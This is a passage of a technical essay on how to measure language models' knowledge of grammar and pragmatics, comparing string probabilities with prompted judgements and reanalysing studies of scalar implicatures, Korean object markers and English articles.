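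The third prediction is the most useful for anyone considering scoring sentences one at a time. Hu and colleagues predict that no probability cut-off will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are not in pairs. They pooled the sentences and calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. None of the five scoring methods they tried exceeded 0.75 on this measure. Average log probability per token did relatively well, as did a method that also subtracts the log frequency of each token. In matched pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

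Evelina Leivada and colleagues take the lack of a probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as evidence against the models. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched alternative, so if models need one, they already differ from people. Hu and colleagues reply that the poor separation follows from how probability works, since implausible grammatical sentences are less probable than plausible ungrammatical ones, and that a fair test has to suit whatever is taking it. Their reply seems to explain why the lack of a cut-off is not evidence of missing knowledge, but evidence that the models have the knowledge still has to come from matched pairs.

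All four versions of the Mina item are grammatical, so g is always 1 and only the probability of the message varies. A cancellation test therefore measures what a grammar test tries to hold constant, a consequence of the theory that Hu and colleagues do not discuss. A message's probability in a conversation can be lower because it contradicts what the speaker has just said, but also because it is infelicitous, off topic or unlikely to be true.

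String probabilities can show that a model distinguishes two carefully matched cases, but not, on their own, which kind of wrongness it has responded to. A surprisal of 3 or 4.1 bits does not by itself indicate whether a continuation is odd or contradictory. To separate the two, a researcher needs to include both kinds of continuation, as Shin and Trott do, and check whether the odd one's surprisal falls between those of the acceptable and contradictory ones.

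### Asking a question instead

A researcher can also describe the conversation to an instruction-tuned model and ask whether "Mina didn't bring salad" is true or false. She can still use probabilities, by comparing the tokens "True" and "False" at the point where the answer begins. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, ignore all other tokens and rescale these two so that they add up to 1:

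P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

The order in which the prompt lists the options can change the answer, so each prompt is run twice, once in each order, and the results are averaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2 when "True" comes first, and 0.3 and 0.5 when "False" comes first. After rescaling so that the two options sum to 1, the probability of "True" is 0.75 in the first order and 0.375 in the second, which averages to about 0.56. The model therefore leans only slightly towards "True", though either order alone would have suggested a stronger preference.

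In one experiment in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the prompt lists "The movie is not excellent" as option 1 and "The movie is excellent" as option 2, and the score is log P(1) − log P(2). The enriched reading comes first in all the example prompts, so a model that tended to answer "1" to everything would score very well.

Some interfaces to commercial models do not give probabilities, but the researcher can ask the same question several times and count the answers. For the closed models in their study, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took five samples for each order of the options, ten in all. Estimates from ten samples move in steps of 0.1 and have a standard error of up to about 0.16, which is coarse for measuring whether a cancelling remark lowered the model's confidence. If the true probability of "True" fell from 0.99 to 0.95, the model would answer "True"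 all ten times both before and after the remark in just over half of such tests, and the change would go unnoticed.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, use sampled answers and probabilities side by side. They ask what a speaker who said "Some boys play" believes, shuffle the options on every trial, repeat each condition with three random seeds, and record the share of answers that choose the enriched reading. Then they supply the opening of the answer themselves, so that the next token must be one of the options, and compute

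L = log [ p(enriched) / p(literal) ]

A positive L means the model favours the enriched reading. Scoring with L requires no interpretation of free text, and L can still change when the sampled answers have all become identical.

When a test asks a question, the model can answer "True" to "Not all places do that" because the statement is plausible, whatever the speaker said. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked for this by removing the conversation from the prompt and asking about the statement alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still gave the "not all" answer for every item with "some". Before attributing an answer to the speaker's words, a researcher has to compare it with the answer the model gives without them, which again means subtracting a baseline.

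Asking a model directly also requires it to understand the question. Hu and colleagues point out that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could learn as much grammar as any other and still be unable to answer whether a sentence is grammatical. The same problem applies to "Would you conclude that…?" Sentence probabilities and direct questions often give different results. The smallest Gemma 4 model that White and Arase tested gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 78% of pairs with common words, but comparing its Yes and No answers favored that sentence in only 56%.

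### Letting the model write the responses

In the methods described so far, the researcher chooses the continuations. This is risky because one fixed sentence represents every way of withdrawing an inference. A model might give "She also brought salad" a low probability because it gives a higher one to Ana adding this in other words, such as "Oh, and a salad."

Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, use a four-step method in which the model generates the responses instead. They study at-issue content, the main point of an utterance as opposed to a side remark. In "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous," the main point is that the librarian is famous, so a natural reply would usually be about that.

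1. **Divide.** Split the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. **Generate.** Give the model each half separately and collect its responses. Kim and Misra sampled with a range of settings and kept the ten most probable responses to each half.
3. **Recombine.** Put the original sentence back together and place each of the twenty responses after it.
4. **Compare.** Set every response to the main point against every response to the side remark, and count how often the response to the main point is more probable.

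With n responses to each half, the result is

preference = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ s(mᵢ | U) > s(aⱼ | U) ], where s(r | U) = log p(r | U) / |r|

U is the whole sentence, mᵢ is a response to the main point, aⱼ is a response to the side remark, and |r| is the number of tokens in a response. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Ten responses to the main point and ten to the side remark give 100 comparisons per sentence. A preference of 0.5 means the model favours neither.

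Kim and Misra used 300 sentences and ten models: Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The main point always came second, so a model might prefer it only because it was more recent. To control for this, they repeated the procedure with "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", in which both halves are main points. The evidence is again a difference between differences: how much stronger the preference for the second half is when the first is only a side remark than when both are main points.

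The preference was stronger with the side remark, and instruction tuning widened the gap between the two structures by about 11 percentage points. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Swapping which fact was the main point made no significant difference, so the result did not depend on the librarian's fame being more interesting than her taste in food.

In a second experiment, every response began with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute", which people often use to object to something said in passing. "Hey, wait a minute" weakened the preference for the main point when there was a side remark to object to, but not when "and" joined the two halves of the sentence. This interaction was about six percentage points. The models still tended to favour the main point, whereas people can shift to the side remark altogether. Instruction tuning made no significant difference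 to the shift.

The method also has drawbacks. Each model is scored on sentences it wrote itself, so a difference between two models may come partly from the sentences. And no step checks that a response concerns the half that prompted it. "How lovely!" fits a librarian being famous as well as it fits a librarian loving pasta, and such responses push the score towards 0.5.

Kim and Misra did not test implicatures, but a researcher could adapt their procedure to do so. The researcher could tell the model that Mina brought pizza and salad, collect what it has Ana say after "She brought pizza", and then repeat this after telling the model that Mina brought only pizza. The researcher could then place both sets of continuations after the neutral context to see which the model expects. Someone would still have to read the continuations, because one like "It was delicious" neither withdraws the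 inference nor keeps it.

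## The Korean object-marker experiments

In Korean, changing the one-syllable particle after a noun can make an exhaustivity inference cancelable or non-cancelable. Shin and Trott ran two experiments on this contrast in 2024. Their seven models are now obsolete. OpenAI withdrew the most successful one, a version of GPT-3, in January 2024, so nobody can reproduce that result. The study is still useful because it tested the same inferences in comprehension and in production. It also reports all its regression coefficients, and some of its conclusions do not match them.

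### Three ways to mark an object

Korean marks a noun's role with a particle. In "Mina-ka pizza-lul kacyewasse" ("Mina brought pizza"), -ka marks the subject and -lul marks the object. The sentence is also grammatical with -nun in place of -lul, or with no particle on the object. The three versions convey different things as answers to "What did Mina bring?" when everybody knows that guests could bring pizza or cake.

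| Marker on "pizza" | Main job | What the answer implies about cake | Can the speaker add "She also brought cake"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lul | Marks the direct object | She didn't bring any | Yes |
| nun | Contrasts the noun with other things under discussion | She didn't bring any | No |
| none | None; common in casual speech | Nothing | Yes |

Nun, which is mainly a discourse marker, carries the non-cancelable inference, while lul, which is mainly a grammatical marker, carries the cancelable one. This may surprise readers who expect cancelable inferences to come from conversation and non-cancelable ones from grammar. A model could know exactly where lul goes in a sentence without having learned either inference. Evidence that it had learned the non-cancelable one would show that it knew something about discourse.

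Linguists usually describe nun as marking a contrastive topic. "Pizza-nun" means roughly "as for pizza", and it suggests that the answer leaves part of the question open. If the speaker knows what Mina brought and singles out pizza this way, the listener concludes that the answer for cake is different. A speaker who then says "She also brought cake" removes the contrast she just drew.

Linguists disagree about whether the inference from nun is non-cancelable, and the answer depends on what counts as cancelling. In an example by Chungmin Lee, someone who is asked whether he has any money replies that he has coins-nun, which implies that he has no banknotes. He can't then add that he has banknotes too, but he can add that he doesn't mean to imply he has none and would rather not say. Grice's later definition counts both continuations as explicit cancellation, so the inference can be cancelled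 in one way but not the other. Shin and Trott tested only continuations that assert the opposite, so "non-cancelable" has that narrower meaning in their study.

The inference from lul looks more like an ordinary implicature, and the subject marker -i/-ka is a parallel case. Kim's *How can Korean -i/ka express exhaustivity?* discusses an exchange in which someone asks what kids like these days and hears "Kids-i like Power Rangers-lul". The reply conveys that kids like only Power Rangers, not that only kids like them, even though "kids" has the marker that many linguists thought was responsible for exhaustivity. The question determines which noun the listener treats as a complete answer.

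Omitting the marker is also very common. *Does Incomplete Syntax Influence Korean Language Model?* (2024) examined 300 examples from each of three datasets and put the share of missing case markers at 54% in dialogues, 22% in sentences written for an inference test, and 80% in news headlines. So a speaker who says *lul* in conversation has often chosen to say it. In full written sentences *lul* is closer to a default, and a model trained mostly on such sentences may have had little opportunity to learn that *lul* can do more than mark the object.

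### Judging the continuation

The first experiment used 48 items like this one, which the models received in Korean.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Context | Sohee knows that Mina and Yuna could receive medals and trophies. |
| Question | Sohee asks what Yuna received. |
| Mina's answer | "Received a medal-lul." *or* "Received a medal-nun." |
| Mina's continuation | "Also received a trophy." *or* "Didn't receive a trophy." *or* "Received only a trophy." |

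Combining two markers with three continuations gives six conditions, with 288 texts in total. The continuation "Also received a trophy" cancels the inference, "Didn't receive a trophy" keeps it, and "Received only a trophy" is the contradictory baseline.

Shin and Trott measured the surprisal of the continuation in six models. Two were the Korean models KoGPT-2 (125 million parameters) and KoGPT-Trinity (1.2 billion). Three were Polyglot-Ko models (3.8, 5.8 and 12.8 billion), trained mainly on Korean text. The sixth was GPT-3 (175 billion), which had further training on human feedback. Shin and Trott could not get the probabilities they needed from a seventh model, a preview version of GPT-4 that they call ChatGPT, so they asked it to rate how appropriate each continuation was on a scale from 1 to 7. They also collected ratings on this scale from 34 native speakers of Korean, each of whom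 rated 24 test items along with fillers that included the contradictions. They converted the ratings to z-scores, which give the distance from that rater's average in standard deviations.

Compared with keeping the inference, canceling it should be worse after nun than after lul. This would produce a positive interaction in surprisal and a negative one in ratings.

| | Measure | Predicted sign | Interaction | p |
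|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoGPT-2 | Surprisal | + | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| KoGPT-Trinity | Surprisal | + | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Polyglot-Ko 3.8B | Surprisal | + | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| Polyglot-Ko 5.8B | Surprisal | + | −0.22 | 0.17 |
| Polyglot-Ko 12.8B | Surprisal | + | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3 | Surprisal | + | 0.21 | <0.001 |
| ChatGPT | Rating | − | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Korean speakers | Rating | − | −0.44 | <0.001 |

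Only GPT-3 and the Korean speakers show a significant interaction, and both interactions have the predicted sign. The four averages behind each interaction also matter, and adding the regression coefficients recovers them. The regression starts from the answer with lul and a kept inference, and adds a coefficient for each change. The speakers' average rating of a withdrawal after nun is therefore 0.75 − 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.44 = 0.28.

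| | lul, kept | lul, withdrawn | nun, kept | nun, withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean speakers (z-score) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT (z-score) | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 (surprisal) | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The speakers' ratings follow the pattern the theory predicts. Three conditions get almost the same rating, and withdrawing the inference after nun gets a clearly lower one, 0.28. That is well above the contradictions, whose scores were negative, but it does not mean that people liked the sentence, because zero is each rater's own average, which the contradictory items pulled down. "Received a medal-nun. Also received a trophy" therefore belongs between a contradiction and an acceptable withdrawal, as an infelicitous remark.

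The ratings for lul are less informative. Speakers accepted withdrawing the inference after lul as readily as keeping it, as expected if the inference is a cancelable implicature. But people who had never drawn any inference from lul would have given the same ratings, so the argument about lul depends on the second experiment.

GPT-3 was also the only one of the six models whose surprisal separated the contradiction from the infelicitous continuation, but its averages are less convincing. The continuation that withdrew the inference was less surprising after nun (0.67) than after lul (0.95). The interaction is positive because surprisal for the continuation that kept the inference fell even further, from 1.07 after lul to 0.58 after nun. If nun simply made any following sentence easier to predict, the drop in both would not be a problem, and the 0.21 difference between the two drops would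 be the penalty for withdrawing the inference.

The Korean wording suggests another explanation. In "Didn't receive a trophy", the word for "trophy" also has nun, whereas in "Also received a trophy" it has a particle meaning "also". After an answer with nun, the kept continuation repeats the marker, as in "medal-nun received, trophy-nun not received". A model that had only learned to expect a second nun after a first would give this continuation a higher probability, and would produce a positive interaction even if it did not penalize withdrawing the inference. A version of the item that left "trophy" unmarked in the kept continuation would have helped separate these explanations.

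ChatGPT's result is easier to interpret, but it does not fit Shin and Trott's description of the model as "somewhat sensitive" to the non-cancelable inference of nun, in line with human speakers. Its interaction has the opposite sign to that of the human speakers. ChatGPT rated the withdrawal 0.58 lower than the kept inference after lul and only 0.34 lower after nun, so the larger drop came after lul, where Korean speakers did not object to the withdrawal at all. Since the interaction was not significant, the safest conclusion is that ChatGPT rated the withdrawal lower after both markers.

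Two of Shin and Trott's remarks about lul also conflict with their coefficients. They first write that the Polyglot-Ko models responded to lul followed by an inference that the speaker keeps. But the models' positive coefficients of 0.65, 0.39 and 0.34 mean that the *withdrawn* inference was more surprising. Shin and Trott say this later, but add that the withdrawal after lul was also more surprising for GPT-3. GPT-3's coefficient is −0.12, so the withdrawal was slightly less surprising.

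The article also probably misprints KoGPT-2's continuation effect, which it gives as −1.14 with a p-value of 0.21. The marker effect and the continuation effect have the same standard error in a balanced design like this one, and KoGPT-2's marker effect of 0.08 with a p-value of 0.46 implies a standard error of about 0.11. An effect of −1.14 would then be ten standard errors from zero, which is inconsistent with a p-value of 0.21. The intended number is presumably −0.14.

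The non-significant results for the five smaller models are only weak evidence that they lack the interaction. The p-values of the Polyglot-Ko models imply standard errors between about 0.13 and 0.20, so only an interaction of roughly 0.25 to 0.39 or more would have been significant. An interaction as large as GPT-3's would have gone undetected. All five estimates are in the wrong direction, but the models also failed to separate the contradiction from the merely odd continuation, so it is hard to attribute their failure to *nun* or to pragmatics.

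### Surprisals worse than a random guess

The intercepts in the same regression, which give the average surprisal of the kept continuation after lul, reveal a bigger problem. The intercept is 1.07 for GPT-3 and between 16.60 and 18.79 for the five other models, although Shin and Trott describe them all as averages per token.

A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a surprisal of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats on every token. (A nat is the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms.) It would need a vocabulary of about 16 million tokens to reach 16.6 nats. Measuring in bits doesn't solve the problem, because the surprisal with 50,000 tokens would be 15.6 bits, still below all five intercepts. A model can do worse than a random guess on an unusual token, but a working Korean model cannot do so on average over sentences as plain as "Didn't receive a trophy".

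The five numbers are therefore not correct per-token averages. They could be totals over all the tokens, since six tokens at 3 nats each would give 18. A programming error that read each token's probability from the wrong position could also produce values this high. The article does not contain enough detail to decide between these explanations.

If the numbers are totals, GPT-3's interaction of 0.21 and the smallest Polyglot-Ko model's −0.21 are on different scales. Over six tokens, −0.21 would be about −0.035 per token. The effect of the continuation would also be hard to interpret, because "Didn't receive a trophy" has an extra word in Korean, although this would affect the interaction less. If the cause was a misaligned calculation, all five models' results in the first experiment would mean little. Either way, the study can't support precise comparisons between GPT-3 and the smaller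 models or show how the effect grows with model size.

### Choosing the marker

The second experiment tested whether models would themselves use the markers to convey that an answer was complete. Each of the 48 items began with a statement of what Mina meant to say, either that Yuna received only the medal or that she received both the medal and the trophy. Sohee then asked what Yuna had received, and Shin and Trott measured the log probability of Mina's answer with lul, with nun and with no marker. Speakers who associate the markers with exhaustivity should prefer lul or nun when Mina means "only the medal", and no marker when she means "both".

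Some answers are more common than others whatever the message, so Shin and Trott subtracted the log probability of the same answer in a prompt without the message:

score(r, m) = log P(r | m, q) − log P(r | q)

Here r is the answer, m is the intended message and q is the question. A positive score means the message made the answer more likely. The subtraction does not affect the interaction between message and marker, because the second term is the same for both messages and cancels out.

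Each item also had two control answers. One repeated the wording of the intended message, such as "received only the medal", and the other contradicted it. A model that uses the message at all should give the repetition a higher score than the contradiction. GPT-3 did, but the other five models struggled to, which again makes it unclear what their other scores measure.

Polyglot-Ko 12.8B, one of those five models, still produced the most striking result of the experiment, an interaction of 0.23 between nun and an exhaustive message (p < 0.001). Adding up its coefficients gives these scores.

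| Answer | Mina means "both" | Mina means "only the medal" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medal received" | −0.60 | −0.56 | 0.04 |
| "Medal-lul received" | −0.66 | −0.62 | 0.04 |
| "Medal-nun received" | −0.80 | −0.53 | 0.27 |

All the scores are negative, so adding either message made every answer less likely. The model mostly learned when not to use *nun*, which scores only slightly higher than the bare noun when Mina means "only the medal" but much lower when she means "both". The lower score makes sense, since "medal-*nun*" would mislead Sohee about the trophy. The result would survive a correction for the twelve interactions tested, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But the model had trouble telling a repetition of the message from a contradiction, and Shin and Trott calculated its probabilities by the same method that gave the impossible averages in the first experiment. The result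 is therefore a reason to repeat the test rather than good evidence that the model used *nun* correctly.

GPT-3 did use the message. All three answers became more likely when Mina meant "only the medal", by 0.59 for the bare noun, 0.63 for lul and 0.53 for nun, but the increase did not depend significantly on the marker. So GPT-3 did not use the non-cancelable inference as a speaker, although it seemed to recognise it in the first experiment. Polyglot-Ko 12.8B seemed to use the inference as a speaker but had not recognised it in the first experiment.

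No model associated lul with an exhaustive message. The six interactions ranged from −0.07 to 0.05, and none was significant. Shin and Trott conclude that an exhaustivity inference probably did not cause the penalties some models gave to withdrawals after lul in the first experiment. They suggest that the models paid more attention to the following verb when the usual object marker came first.

ChatGPT and 35 Korean speakers answered a simpler version of the question. They saw the intended message and chose between a marked and an unmarked answer. The marker was lul in some trials and nun in others. People chose the marked answer more often when Mina meant "only the medal". ChatGPT often changed its choice when Shin and Trott swapped the order of the two options. Where its choices were consistent, ChatGPT, unlike people, tended to choose the unmarked answer for exhaustive messages.

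The instructions may have contributed to this. ChatGPT's system message told it to choose as one would speak in everyday conversation, where bare objects are common, while the human participants were asked to choose the most appropriate reply. The difference would not explain why ChatGPT's choice changed with the order of the options, but it makes the comparison with people less direct.

Shin and Trott conclude more broadly that the discourse meaning of a grammatical marker can be harder for a language model to learn than that of a discourse marker. The human choices support the premise that lul has a discourse meaning, but the model results are weaker evidence for the conclusion. GPT-3 was the only model to pass the controls in both experiments, and in production it failed with both nun and lul. Its better result with nun in the first experiment could be due to the repeated marker.

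### What the dissertation adds

Shin continued the work with Korean speakers in a 2024 dissertation, *Human and language model experiments in Korean discourse pragmatics*. Shin confirms that the inference from lul is cancelable and the one from nun is not, and that speakers can leave out lul and the exhaustivity it conveys. Shin also reports that language models do not fully capture how speakers use the two markers.

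It also found that lul tends to convey exhaustivity even when the people in the conversation have not identified any alternatives, but the exhaustivity of nun depends more on what they both know. In the 2024 experiments, the human participants read a longer story about the race, while the models, including ChatGPT, got only a sentence about the prizes that Sohee knew were possible. The models were not told that Mina knew what Yuna had received, or that Mina and Sohee had the same prizes in mind. They therefore had less of the information on which nun depends, which could explain part of the gap between people and models.

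### Judging and producing in later models

GPT-3 and Polyglot-Ko 12.8B each did better on one side of the Korean task. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared the two sides more systematically, though with other inferences. They tested 14 models as "listeners", which judged whether a response was appropriate, and as "speakers", which had to produce one.

Sieker and Zarrieß's most useful task for this purpose tests "the" and "a" in German. In one item, translated here, Jan's mother bought a pear and two bananas, and Jan received one of the fruits. "The banana" is wrong because there were two, and "a pear" would be odd because there was only one. The reasoning resembles that for "some" and "all", since a speaker who uses the weaker "a" suggests that the stronger "the" would not fit. As speakers, the models chose between two words to fill a gap, and as listeners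 they judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Both tasks offer two options, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy as listener | Accuracy as speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Nine of the 14 models scored at least 16 percentage points higher as listeners than as speakers. Speaking errors were concentrated in sentences that required "the". Many models preferred "a" by default, possibly copying it from the context sentence. Default preferences might also explain why ChatGPT chose the bare noun in Korean. The two newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always chose the right word as speakers but made some mistakes as listeners.

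The other two tasks are easier for the listener, which inflates the gap. One uses German questions that assume something false about politics. Speakers had to notice the falsehood themselves while answering freely, whereas listeners read a statement of the falsehood and chose one of three labels for somebody's answer. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B scored 0.02 as a speaker and 0.33 as a listener, but 0.33 is also the score expected from guessing among three labels. In the other task, a logic task, listeners answered "True" or "False" and speakers had to supply a missing colour. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 0.36 and 0.56 as listeners, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.51 as a listener and 0.03 as a speaker, mainly because guessing a colour is harder than guessing between two words. GPT-5 scored 1.00 in both roles.

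Sieker and Zarrieß also found that models, acting as speakers, often failed to choose correctly between "the" and "a" on items they had judged correctly. GPT-4o chose the right word in 64% of the items it had judged correctly and in all of the few it had misjudged. This is probably because models tended to choose wrongly when the answer was "the" but made more mistakes as judges when it was "a". The study did not test implicatures, and Sieker and Zarrieß caution that the gap between judging and choosing may not extend to them.

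Qiu, Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason for such gaps in *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which uses a guessing game. A speaker knows a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold and gives a clue to help a listener guess it. One person gave the clue "early winter" for a number near the cold end. Without step-by-step reasoning, the largest models guessed almost as accurately as people, but their guesses varied less than guesses from different people.

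To improve the models' performance, Qiu and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical version of Grice's cooperative speaker. The speaker considers several possible utterances and prefers those from which a listener would recover the intended message:

P(speaker says u | message s) = P(listener infers s | u) / Σᵤ′ P(listener infers s | u′)

Here u′ ranges over all the utterances being compared. To illustrate with invented numbers for the Korean markers, suppose a listener infers "only the medal" with probability 0.9 after nun, 0.6 after lul and 0.5 after the bare noun, and otherwise infers "both".

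| Answer | Listener infers "only the medal" | Speaker's choice for "only the medal" | Speaker's choice for "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nun | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| lul | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first column adds up to 2.0, so nun gets 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45 when the message is "only the medal". A model that understood the markers as a listener could therefore use this calculation to choose them sensibly as a speaker. In the guessing game, models gave better clues with the calculation than with either direct answers or step-by-step reasoning, but their guesses did not improve significantly. This suggests that the models already had some knowledge of how a listener would interpret a clue but did not fully use it when writing one. If so, a failure in production does not show that a model lacks the inference.

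The Korean study tests whether models can learn both the grammar of a function word and its use in conversation. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) ask the same question about "the" and "a", and compare 45 models with two-year-old children. Using recordings of 12 mothers and their children, they hid each "the" or "a" in the children's speech and measured the probability a model gave to each word at that point.

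For grammar, they measured the proportion of nouns that appear with both words, because a child who has only memorised phrases such as "the bathroom" would use fewer nouns with both. Many nouns occur only once or twice in a recording, so even a fluent speaker uses most of them with only one of the words. The children averaged 0.251, and a statistical model of a speaker who combines the words and nouns freely predicted 0.242.

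For conversation, they measured how often a speaker switches between "a/an" and "the" after someone else has mentioned the same noun. When a mother says "I'll make you a gate," her child keeps the article and answers "Found a gate." When another mother asks "Have you ever had an itch?", her child changes it and replies "That's the itch over there." The other article would be grammatical in either reply but wrong for the conversation. For a model, they averaged the probability it gives to switching articles and compared this with how often adults switch when talking to each other.

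No model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, an estimated 10 to 20 million words, passed both tests, but two models trained on far more did. So a model can learn both sides of a function word from text, at least for two of the most common words in English. The failures with lul in 2024 may partly reflect how much Korean conversation was in the models' training data.

The hidden-word method would also work for lul and nun. A researcher could take recorded Korean conversations, remove the object markers, and compare a model's probabilities for lul, nun and no marker with what the speakers said. The recordings would also include the earlier conversation that the medal items lack. But someone would still have to judge whether the speaker meant each answer to be complete, and Vázquez Martínez and Yang designed their counts to avoid this kind of interpretation.

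## Direct probabilities compared with prompted judgements

Shin and Trott's comparison of GPT-3's surprisal with ChatGPT's ratings makes sense only if the two methods measure the same ability. The methods agree only modestly on grammar and hardly at all on scalar implicatures.

### Why the two can disagree

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected to drawing conclusions about language models from their answers to questions about sentences, because such questions test two abilities at once. A researcher can check whether a model has learned that "The keys to the cabinet" calls for "are" and not "is" by comparing the probabilities of the two words after the phrase. If the researcher instead asks "What word is most likely to come next?", the model must also understand the question and report the result. A wrong answer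 could come from a failure at either step.

Hu and Levy tested six models that are now long out of date: three sizes of Flan-T5, Google's family of instruction-tuned models, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models finished sentences, chose between "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", judged whether a single sentence was good English, and chose the better of two sentences. For each task, Hu and Levy compared a score taken directly from the model's probabilities with scores from three different prompts. The direct scores were nearly always at least as good. The two methods agreed less as the tasks and prompts became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. They suggested that if models have a competence that differs from their performance, string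 probabilities reflect the competence and answers to prompts reflect the performance.

Later work suggests that this ranking holds only for smaller models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Direct measurement did better for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompting did better for the rest. Most models scored well with both methods, but the two often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

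Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers are reports about its own probabilities. If they are, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The answers did not match the model's own probabilities any better. Prompted answers reflect real knowledge, but they are therefore a separate source of evidence rather than a noisy measure of the probabilities.

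Hu and Levy's case is weaker still for implicatures. The two sentences in a good grammar pair express the same message, but "The movie is excellent" and "The movie is not excellent" contradict each other. Their probabilities after "The movie is good" indicate which one a speaker is more likely to say next, whereas an implicature is something a listener concludes. A speaker who trusts her listener to infer "not excellent" has little reason to say it, so a model could have learned the inference perfectly and still give that sentence a low probability.

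### How people vary between word pairs

A scalar test needs human rates for comparison, rather than one right answer per item as in a grammar test, because people draw the inference more often for some word pairs than for others (scalar diversity). In *Scalar diversity*, van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2016) looked for the causes of this variation. None of their measures of how easily the stronger word comes to mind predicted the rates. How clearly the two words differ predicted them weakly. Distance in meaning explained 3% of the variation, and boundedness, which is whether the stronger word names an end point such as "all" or "free", explained 10%.

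The experiment in *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* confirmed the effect of boundedness but found an exception. People seldom inferred "not spotless" from "clean" or "not parched" from "dry", although "spotless" and "parched" name end points. In such pairs the weaker word already names the end point, and the stronger word is only more precise.

In *What could have been said?*, Ronai and Xiang collected rates for 60 pairs from 40 participants. They asked the same kind of yes-or-no question as van Tiel, for example whether Mary, who says "The movie is good", thinks the movie is not excellent. The rate of "yes" answers averaged 38.7% and ranged from 2.5% for "scared"/"petrified" and "tired"/"exhausted" to 95% for "partially"/"completely".

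A range says little about how evenly the rates are spread, so Ronai and Xiang also calculated their relative entropy. They divided each pair's rate by the sum of all 60 rates to get a share p(x), then compared these shares with equal shares of 1/60:

D = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / (1/60) ]

D is 0 if every pair has the same rate and 5.907 if only one pair ever triggers the inference. The human rates gave a D of 0.466. When someone first asked Mary "Is the movie excellent?", D fell to 0.123, and when Mary said "The movie is only good", it fell to 0.046. When the question and "only" were combined, people drew the inference almost every time and the variation nearly disappeared.

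Ronai and Xiang attribute this to two sources of uncertainty. Listeners may not know which alternative matters, and even if they do, they may not be sure the speaker means to reject it. The question settles which alternative matters, and "only" requires the listener to reject it. A model that always infers "not excellent" therefore matches people when both the question and "only" are present, but not when Mary simply says the movie is good.

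### Sixty word pairs in six models

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ye-eun Cho, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far of the two methods on scalar implicatures. Cho took the 60 pairs from Ronai and Xiang and had GPT-4o write 100 sentences for each, making 6,000 items. Each item had a sentence with the weaker word ("The movie is good"), an enriched reading ("The movie is not excellent") and a sentence with the stronger word ("The movie is excellent"). Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and the 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2, an instruction-tuned family from Alibaba.

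The direct measure compared the probabilities of the last two sentences after the first. For the prompted measures, Cho used two settings.

| Setting | What the prompt asks | When the model counts as drawing the implicature |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | Can you conclude from "The movie is good" that "The movie is not excellent"? Yes or No. A separate prompt asks the same about "The movie is excellent". | "Yes" is more probable for "not excellent" than for "excellent" |
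| Paired choice | Which of two sentences follows from "The movie is good"? Option 1 is "The movie is not excellent" and option 2 is "The movie is excellent". | "1" is more probable than "2" |

Each setting had three prompt wordings, modelled on Hu and Levy's. The simple prompt began with the question, the instruction prompt began with "You are a helpful writing assistant", and the complex prompt put the sentences to be judged before the question.

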